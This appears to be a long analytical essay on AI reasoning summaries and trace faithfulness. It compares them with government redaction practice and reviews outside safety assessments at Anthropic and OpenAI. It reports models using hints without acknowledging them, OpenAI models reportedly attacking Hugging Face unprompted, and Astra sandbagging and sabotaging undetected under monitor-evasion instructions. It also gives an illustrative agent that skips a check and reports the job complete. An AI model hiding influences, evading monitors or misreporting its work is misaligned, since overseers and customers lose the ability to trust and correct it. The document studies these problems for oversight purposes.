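For GPT-5.5, the researchers had only the summaries. In 21 of the cases where the model wrongly rejected a provable statement, the reasons given in the summary relied on treating other provable facts as unprovable. The paper takes this as evidence that the model's reasoning was unfaithful. That may be so, but the summariser could also have introduced the mistake, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened.

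### Hints that models used without mentioning

A more direct test is to deliberately influence a model's answer and see whether the trace mentions the influence. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions.

1. Each model answered every question without help.
2. It answered again with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer. For example, the hint might attribute that answer to a Stanford professor.
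3. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the trace and judged whether it acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

In the experiment's 41,832 runs, a written hint changed the answer 10,276 times. The hint was acknowledged in 69.7% of the traces from those runs, so a reader would miss its influence about three times in ten on average. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

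Young also searched the traces and final answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained them, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Traces are usually longer than answers, so chance matches may explain part of the gap, but they don't adequately explain a difference of 93 points.

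If an influence on a model's answer appears only in its hidden reasoning, the user can learn about it only from the summary. A summariser that keeps only the steps leading to the answer could easily drop a passing remark about a professor.

### A dispute about the numbers

The 69.7% figure depends heavily on the judging method. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a search for telltale phrases in the same 10,276 cases found that 74.4% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the cases the search had missed.

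The table compares this combined method with the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag attached to the question contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

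The combined method and Claude disagree most about the professor cases. Only the combined method accepted 883 of them, while only Claude accepted two. For example, a trace might say "The professor thinks it's B. Let me work through the options" and then argue for B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor, but a stricter judge may decide that the trace presents B as the model's own conclusion.

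The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 under the combined method and seventh under Claude's judgments. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods give 94.8% and 74.8%, while an earlier study that used less explicit hints reported 39%. If a company advertised a single faithfulness score for its traces, customers would therefore learn very little from it unless the company also published the method.

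Young doesn't argue that any one method is correct, and the best choice probably depends on the purpose. A user who sees that the trace mentions a professor can consider whether the professor's opinion mattered, so the looser count is a reasonable guide to what she could find out. The stricter count is better for judging whether the trace explains the answer.

### Why an unfaithful trace can still be useful

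Some researchers reply that these experiments set too high a standard. They argue that a trace doesn't have to record everything that influenced a model, as long as dangerous behaviour tends to leave signs in it. OpenAI's 2025 finding in favour of monitoring traces, which came from 13 evaluations in 24 environments, supports this view.

Traces have also been useful outside the laboratory. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that reading the traces was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

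Both sides can be right, because a trace is better evidence of what it contains than of what it lacks. If a model writes that it will cheat on a test, an investigator has good reason to look at the test, but a model whose trace contains nothing suspicious may still have used a hint without mentioning it. A summary weakens both kinds of evidence, since the summariser may have left out an admission of cheating.

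Hints, such as a professor's answer, are also unusually easy for a model to use without writing anything down. A model can't plan a long attack on a company's computers that way. It can do only so much computation in one step, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, so the difficult parts of its reasoning tend to end up in the trace. A change in how companies build their models could weaken this tendency.

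### Reasoning that never becomes text

A language model normally passes its internal data through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, it repeats some of those layers several times before writing the next token. A 100-layer model that runs all its layers twice does 200 layers' worth of computation without more parameters. This can make a model cheaper to run for a given level of ability. But the results of each extra pass are numbers inside the model and never appear in the trace.

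In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used this method in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. Safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in one step. A model that can do at most twice as much still has to write down a lot of its reasoning.

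This addresses the worry about Astra better than the worry about its successors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, feared that OpenAI would extend the method until a model did almost all of its reasoning internally, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Others thought rival companies would copy the method and go further. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

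OpenAI's own tests gave the critics some support. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes committed sabotage that the monitors missed. The company found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

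None of this shows that recurrent depth caused the decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed it to the models' greater intelligence and not to changes in their architecture. According to Sify, the researcher Sebastian Raschka similarly cautioned that nobody had publicly confirmed a link.

Korbak's explanation is not much more comforting, because OpenAI could stop using recurrent depth but is not going to stop making its models more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki, who wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring traces was "progressively diminishing". In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo found no explanation of how the company would set that limit.

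A government official who settles a matter by phone may also leave nothing in the file to redact or summarise. A historian can at least interview the official or look for a gap in the correspondence, but a customer who reads a summary of Astra's reasoning can't tell how much of the work the model did without writing it down. The number of reasoning tokens on the bill doesn't help, because it counts only what the model wrote.

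## Checking a summary against a source the public cannot see

Suppose the FBI wants to tap the shipowner's phone and relies partly on the port memo. It has to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and hears only the government's side. The shipowner will probably never learn of the application, so he can't point out that the informant has been wrong before. The judge depends on a summary of the evidence written by the people who want the warrant.

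### The Woods file

In 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded the next year with the Woods Procedures, designed to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how they work.

The case agent compiles a Woods file, which must contain a supporting document for every factual statement in the application. If the application uses an informant, the agent must also confirm the application's description of the informant's reliability, normally with the agent who handles the informant or that agent's supervisor. The case agent and a supervisor then sign a form stating that they have checked each statement against the file. When the FBI applies to renew the surveillance, the agent must verify the old statements again.

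In the shipowner's case, the port memo would go into the file to support the sentence about two arms shipments. If somebody then asks the question about reliability, the clerk's poor record should come up.

In December 2019, the Inspector General found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor the former Trump adviser Carter Page, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. One concerned the FBI's description of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports it had used. The description overstated Steele's credentials, and the FBI had not obtained his handling agent's approval for it, according to an Inspector General footnote quoted in emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (2021).

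The FBI also left out evidence in Page's favour. Another US agency had approved him as a contact for five years, and he had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Without that information, the dealings looked more suspicious.

### Twenty-nine more applications

The Inspector General then examined 29 other applications from eight FBI offices to find out whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, with an average of about 20 per application. The FBI and the Justice Department then did their own review and reported the errors to the court.

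| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors the department reported to the court | 209, in 27 of the 29 applications |
| Errors among these that the department considered material | 4 |
| Other statements with no adequate support in the Woods file, although the FBI later found it elsewhere | 209 |
| Missing or incomplete Woods files, among more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020 | 183 |

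The department argued that few of the errors mattered. It counted an error as material only if it could have influenced the court's decision, and it concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the case for surveillance. Lawfare also found the audit less alarming than its opening pages suggested, because errors of this kind could not plausibly have misled the court.

That is probably fair for most of the errors, such as the 42 wrong dates. But the department was judging its own applications, and the Inspector General gave no opinion on which errors were material. Some of the errors the department classed as immaterial were more than typing mistakes. One application stated that a target had returned from a country that worried counterintelligence officials, but the supporting document named a country on a different continent.

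### What a supported claim can hide

Two of the four material errors were omissions. In one, the FBI left out a required statement about an informant's reliability. In the other, it told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but not that he had apparently done so to provoke the police. What it told the court was true, and the agent could have produced a document to prove it. But the evidence also contained the missing context, so a reviewer who read it with some care could notice the omission.

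A reviewer can't find an omission this way if the missing fact is in a document nobody put in the file. The Inspector General did not look for relevant facts missing from the 29 applications, so the audit can't show whether any of them left out favourable evidence as the Page applications did. A perfect Woods file would prove that the FBI had support for everything it told the judge, but the judge could still have a misleading picture.

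A similar check on reasoning summaries would require that a passage in the trace support each sentence of the summary. It would catch the summary that stated a guess about an area as fact. But the summary of the letter-pairing problem, which covered only the end of the trace, could pass. To find what it left out, a checker would have to start from the trace and ask which parts a reader needed.

Checking a summary against its source is easier with a trace than with an FBI investigation. The relevant evidence about Page was spread across several files and agencies, while a trace is a single text. A checker who has read all of it knows everything the summariser could have reported from it.

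### What the law requires of redacted AI reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to set rules for redacting the safety documents of companies that build the most powerful AI models. These companies must publish a report when they release a new model. The largest must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

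A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

This gives readers something like a Vaughn index, but no judge routinely reads the original. The state can sue a company that breaks the law, and the five-year rule means the evidence should still exist if it sues. A company may not redact text to avoid embarrassment, but "trade secrets" is a broad category, and the company initially decides what belongs in it.

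New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule in its RAISE Act of 2025. It would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety plan for as long as it offered the model and for five years afterwards. The state's attorney general could have asked to see the plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, including on redaction. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

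The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign it send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

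An official in Brussels can therefore routinely compare the public version with the original, while an official in California would normally need a reason to ask for the original. All three sets of rules cover documents about a model's safety, but none requires a company to keep the traces behind its reasoning summaries or to let anyone compare the two.

### What METR read in Anthropic's reports

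Some companies have agreed to let outside reviewers compare their public and private safety reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025 and found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought several of the supporting arguments were weak (METR, 2026).

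METR reached a less favourable conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a report on the models Anthropic had in July, working only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

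The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. But the redactions also made the company look better, and the public could not have discovered this from the published report.

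An outside reviewer can deal with this problem without revealing the secret. METR did not need to publish the examples to report that they pointed to weaker monitoring. The company would have described what it removed and why in a redaction log, but it probably would not have said that the missing text would make readers trust the company less.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from reporting this, because the terms of the October review let it veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR disclosed these rights at the top of the review.

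### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In November METR published two more reviews, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were much heavier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

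METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This table is a kind of redaction log, written by METR rather than by the company that wanted the secrecy.

The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it said the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

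*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version that METR read. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

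The public sentence matches Anthropic's central estimate but leaves out the admission that the true figure might be higher. Many readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was comfortably below 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The omission is much the same fault as the missing hedges in the White Paper on Iraq, except that here it made a danger look smaller.

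### Assessors inside the companies

METR wrote the October review before Anthropic changed its arrangements for outside evaluators. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

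Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

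Losing the veto matters because a company could use one to hide that a review took place. But the November assessment shows how much a company can withhold through redaction alone. Readers learned what METR had concluded without seeing most of the best evidence for it. They had to trust METR much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic, though METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

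OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with a separate task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
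- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give it samples from the model at different stages of training, as well as monitoring records.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff may read raw reasoning traces from a handful of models.
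- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says it doesn't have that access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

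An assessor who learns something from an employee may also have trouble publishing it. Apollo can use the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Noble proposed a similar check on the Attorney General.

The table compares the terms that the assessors have described in most detail.

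| Assessment | What the company may do to the report | What the assessor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Veto it or redact any part | That Anthropic had these powers and whether it used them |
| METR's November reviews of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
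| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then compare the redacted report with the original, which is useful if OpenAI's managers remove too much. But the committee belongs to the same organisation, and the public will have no way of knowing what it concluded from the comparison.

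### Who may compare summaries with traces?

Several outside groups can read hidden reasoning, but none of their announced assignments includes checking the summaries that customers see. Their work is about whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether the company's monitors could detect reasoning about undermining control, but customers don't see the material those monitors read.

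Outsiders had access to traces before the recent agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided raw traces from their most capable internal models. METR used them to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

The assessors' priorities are reasonable, since a model that sabotages its developer could do far more harm than a poor summary. But they could also check summaries with little extra work. An assessor with raw traces from a released model would need only the matching summaries, which the company already produces. METR's staff at Anthropic may already have enough access to try this. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

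The usual obstacles to publication would also matter less. Transluce's ban on reporting results from internal models would not apply, because customers receive summaries only from released models. The main result would be a count, such as four out of 300 summaries that left out a serious doubt. The company would have little reason to redact that count, because a rival could not use it to train a model.

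### How many summaries to check

Nobody needs to read every trace to find out whether serious errors are common. Suppose an assessor picks 300 summaries at random, compares each with its trace and finds no serious error. If 1% of all summaries contained one, the chance of getting 300 good ones in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1% of all the summaries contained serious errors, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be just under 5%. An assessor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For other large samples with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries checked. With one serious error in the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

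The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every serious error. A checker who doesn't understand a proof may not notice that the summary omits its weakest step. If she catches only half the errors, the limit doubles.

| Random summaries checked, with no serious error found | Limit if the checker catches every error | Limit if she catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
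| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The assessor can test the checker by secretly adding errors to some summaries. If the checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors, she is catching about 80%, and the limit for 300 summaries becomes roughly 1.2%. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so even this figure could be too optimistic.

If the average trace is 5,000 words long, 300 traces contain 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Difficult traces would take longer, but a team of six could probably finish in a few weeks.

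The assessor also has to define a serious error before starting. In the dispute over the FBI's applications, the same review yielded a count of either 209 errors or four, depending on the definition. If the company decides afterwards which errors count, it can make almost any result look good.

How the summaries are chosen matters as much as how many are checked. The Inspector General selected his 29 applications by judgment, so nobody can use them to calculate an error rate for the 3,399 similar applications the FBI made in those five years. An AI company that chose the summaries itself, or knew in advance which ones the assessor would read, could produce a sample without errors even if its summariser was poor. Using invented questions would keep customers' conversations private, but the result would apply only to questions of that kind.

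Even at a rate just below 1%, a million summaries would include nearly 10,000 with serious errors, and these might be concentrated in one subject. If 2% of summaries concern drug doses, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no errors in those six would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% among summaries about drug doses. To reassure the pharmacist, an assessor would have to check 300 summaries on that subject.

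## A procedure for releasing reasoning summaries

Random checks can show how often reasoning summaries leave out something serious, but they don't improve the summaries. Governments have tried many rules for redacting documents well, and their failures show fairly clearly which rules matter. Some of these rules would suit an AI company, but others depend on a person reading every document or a judge hearing complaints.

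### What the cases have in common

| Fault | In government | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| The body that writes the summary has a stake in how it reads | Barr's letter about Mueller's report | Anthropic's public statement that its research speedup was "not yet" twofold |
| Doubts disappear | The White Paper on Iraq | A guess about an area that a summary of Claude's reasoning gave as a result |
| Harmless releases add up | Census tables that exposed individual residents | Summaries of thousands of traces, which can help train a rival's model |
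| No outsider routinely compares the release with its source | The Epstein files, released without a redaction log | Reasoning summaries, which no outside assessor has the task of checking |

Someone with access to the original found the fault in each of the misleading summaries. Mueller had written the report that Barr described, METR had Anthropic's private version, and Panfilov and colleagues had recovered the traces. The summaries alone gave readers little reason for suspicion. Keeping the original and letting somebody read it therefore matters more than any rule for writing the summary.

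### Where AI differs

The Justice Department struggled to review a few million pages about Epstein, even with hundreds of lawyers. A company that produced ten million traces a day would need more than 100,000 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each, so software has to apply the rules and people can check only a sample.

Users can also ask the same question again. The model writes a new trace each time, and the new summary may include what the last one left out, whereas a historian who requests the port memo twice should get the same text. If the historian thinks an agency has withheld too much, she can go to a judge or the appeals panel, but a customer with a bad reasoning summary can complain only to the company that produced it.

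A reasoning trace is also a less dependable source than an intelligence report. The report may be wrong about the world, but it normally records what the officer decided to report, whereas a trace may not record what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A summary should therefore attribute reasons to the trace rather than present them as the cause of the answer.

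AI companies have an easier job in one way, because they can test a summariser as nobody could test the drafting of the White Paper. A company can run it on thousands of old traces and count the mistakes before any customer sees the results.

### Seven steps

The procedure below combines rules from the government cases with proposals from AI research. Nobody seems to have tested all of it together.

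| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Withhold text only for a stated harm | Inference from freedom of information law |
| 2. Mark each gap and its type | Inference from Vaughn indexes and the labelled redactions in Mueller's report |
| 3. Keep doubts, abandoned attempts and the order of events | Published methods for checking other kinds of text |
| 4. Write one summary per trace and store it | Inference from documents that two offices redacted differently |
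| 5. Send no hidden text with the summary | A published attack and proposed fixes, both from Panfilov and colleagues |
| 6. Limit what a user can collect over time | A proposal from Javaheri and colleagues, with no working method yet |
| 7. Keep the trace, the summary and the redaction log for auditors, with a fingerprint | Published protocols with other purposes |

### What to withhold and how to mark it

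A company would start by publishing a short list of harms that justify withholding a passage, such as exposing private data, spreading dangerous instructions or helping a rival copy the model. For each passage it withheld, it would record one of these harms in the redaction log. Embarrassment would not be on the list, just as it isn't a lawful reason for classifying a document.

Of the reasons for withholding a passage, the risk of helping a rival is the easiest to abuse, because it could apply to any competent reasoning. A company that gives this reason should have to show that the passage would help a rival, which the company can test.

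Even a good summary leaves out most of the trace, so marking every omission would make the summary unreadable. The company needs to mark only what it withheld on purpose and what nobody can understand. Panfilov and colleagues recovered a GPT-5 trace about a broken operating system that repeatedly breaks into fragments such as "But overshadow" and "Time soared". To summarize that passage fluently, the summarizer would have to invent a meaning for it. It would be more honest to note that several hundred words are unintelligible, and the customer would then know to be careful with the answer.

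### Keeping the doubts

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a company's summary may remove the hedging and backtracking that a reader needs to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this and left the gap between traces and summaries for later work to study.

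*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) starts from a draft explanation of an AI system's behaviour, splits it into single claims, and plans up to three tests for each claim that needs checking. If the claim is that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the checker can change the state of the game and see what the agent does. A claim is credited only if it passes a test that could have contradicted it. Testing a reasoning summary is simpler, because the checker can look for lines in the trace that support or contradict each claim.

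Like a Woods file, this check can miss an omission, so a second check has to start from the trace. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a standard record of an AI system's reasoning, with places for what the system claimed, what it tested, what failed and what is missing. A summariser that had to fill in this record before writing prose would have a specific place to list a check the system skipped. *TRACE* doesn't propose this use, so it is an inference.

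The checker also needs good questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a ready-made list for judging summaries. Two of the questions are whether the summary presents speculation as certain and whether it describes a planned action as if it had already happened. Both faults are likely in summaries of an AI agent's work.

Automated checkers make many mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test on 148 agent traces in which researchers had already marked the errors. The best model scored 11%. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the correct answers and had them judge another model's analyses of computer code. For one set of 59 analyses, their verdict matched the human reviewer's 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 53%.

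Those tasks were harder than comparing a summary with a trace, because the checker had to find mistakes in the reasoning itself. But the results were poor enough that people should still check a random sample.

### One summary with nothing underneath

Two summaries of the same trace can together leak a secret, as two differently redacted copies of the port memo could. The company should therefore write one summary, store it and send the same text whenever anyone asks. It would also have to wait until the reasoning ended, because a later line can change what an earlier one means. Until then, customers could see a plain progress notice, such as the number of files the model had read, though those who like watching the reasoning as it happens would find this less interesting.

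The company should send the summary without the hidden text, which it can keep on its own servers. If it still wants to send an encrypted copy of that text, Panfilov and colleagues recommend tying the copy to the user's account and the conversation, so that it won't work anywhere else. Some companies delete the reasoning after each turn, so it can't leak later but can't be audited either.

Limiting what a user can collect over time is the least developed step, because no equivalent of differential privacy exists for prose. A company could at least check each new summary together with those the same user has already received. Javaheri and colleagues think existing checks across many requests probably detect copying only after it has happened.

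### An agent that skips a check

Suppose a pharmacy asks an AI agent to move its prescription records to a new server. The agent answers, "The move is complete." Its trace has ten lines.

1. I need to copy the prescription records to the new server and make sure none get lost.
2. The settings file has the database password, heron-4471.
3. The copy stopped at 60%. Perhaps it hit a time limit.
4. I'll try again in smaller batches. That worked.
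5. The old server has 48,210 records and the new one has 48,198, so 12 are missing.
6. They might be duplicates that the new system drops. That's a guess.
7. I should look up those 12 on the old server.
8. That would take 20 minutes. Skip it.
9. I opened five records on the new server, and all five look right.
10. Report that the move is complete.

A poor summary might read:

> I logged in with the password heron-4471 and copied the prescription records in batches. The new system removed 12 duplicate records. I then checked the records, found them correct and completed the move.

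Each sentence has some basis in the trace, but the summary reveals the password and states the guess as fact. It also uses the five records in line 9 in place of the check that the agent skipped. The pharmacy would have no reason to look for 12 prescriptions that may have disappeared.

A better summary would read:

> The model read the database login from a settings file [password withheld]. Its first attempt to copy the records stopped at 60%, perhaps because of a time limit. A second attempt in smaller batches finished, but the new server had 12 fewer records than the old one. The model guessed that the missing records were duplicates. It considered looking them up on the old server but skipped this because it would take 20 minutes. It opened five records, which looked right, and reported the move as complete.

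This version is in the third person, so readers won't mistake it for the trace. The redaction log would also record that line 2 contained a password that anyone could use to read patients' prescriptions.

The better summary is almost as long as the trace, and a summary that close in length would be useless for a trace of several thousand lines. But long traces contain more that a summary can safely drop. *HANSEL* (2026) analysed the logs of AI agents that browse the web and found that the few steps that matter for checking their work are often buried among many irrelevant ones.

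The skipped check is a realistic fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. That is about 54% of all runs (0.68 × 0.80), so the final report would often mislead a customer who reads nothing else.

### Do both readers give the same answers?

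The first measure tests whether a summary accurately reflects the reasoning trace. One group of people reads the trace, another reads the summary, and both answer the same questions. The basic score is the share of questions on which the two groups agree.

| Question | Trace | Poor summary | Better summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the first attempt to copy the records work? | No | Can't tell | No |
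| Could any prescriptions be missing? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the model find out why there were 12 fewer records? | No | Yes | No |
| Did it look up the 12 records on the old server? | No | Can't tell | No |
| Did the records that it opened look right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The poor summary scores 20% and the better one 100%. Two of the poor summary's failures are wrong answers. The company should count these separately, because a reader with a wrong answer, unlike one who can't tell, doesn't know to ask.

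*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) uses a version of this test, in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions from an article and from its summary. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) includes a weaker test, which checks whether the summary gives a reader enough information to answer a question about the source. The answers also have to match, because the weaker test alone could pass the poor summary's false statement about duplicates, which does answer the question of why 12 records are missing.

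Raw agreement can also mislead. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and two people who read the same trace won't always agree. In the code test by Li and colleagues, two human reviewers with the same material agreed only moderately. A fairer score compares the summary with both limits:

score = (S − A) / (T − A)

Here S is how often readers of the summary agree with readers of the trace, A is how often people who see only the model's answer agree with readers of the trace, and T is how often two readers of the trace agree with each other. If S is 75%, A is 50% and T is 90%, the score is 25/40, or about 63%. An empty summary would score zero, and a misleading one could score below zero.

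The questions should reflect what the reader has to do, as a court's test of a substitute does. An auditor should write them from the trace before seeing the summary and keep some of them secret. Otherwise the company could train its summariser to answer only those questions.

### What does an adversary gain?

The second measure, which tests safety, is the adversary's result with the answers and summaries minus the result with the answers alone. For distillation, the result is a student model's test score. The adversary should use the best available method in both cases, because a weak method in the answers-only case makes the summaries look more dangerous than they are.

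Zhang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-5.4 mini show how much this matters. The table gives the scores of two student models, Qwen and Llama, after training on traces invented with the summaries, traces invented without them, or R1's own traces.

| Student and test | Invented from answers | Invented from answers and summaries | Gain in points | R1's own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 71.8% | 76.0% | 4.2 | 72.2% |
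| Qwen, JEEBench | 41.6% | 43.7% | 2.1 | 43.7% |
| Qwen, programming | 27.7% | 28.9% | 1.2 | 33.2% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 47.2% | 52.4% | 5.2 | 59.6% |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6% | 19.9% | 3.3 | 23.8% |
| Llama, programming | 9.7% | 10.0% | 0.3 | 9.8% |

Qwen trained directly on the answers, with no invented traces, scored 68.4% on MATH500. A company using this baseline would report a gain of 7.6 points from its summaries. But 3.4 of those points came from inventing traces, which the adversary could do without summaries.

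In four of the six rows, R1's free traces were at least as useful as those invented with the summaries. This result depends on how far the company's model is ahead of the open ones, so the company would have to repeat the test for each new model. It should also train the student with reinforcement learning before scoring it.

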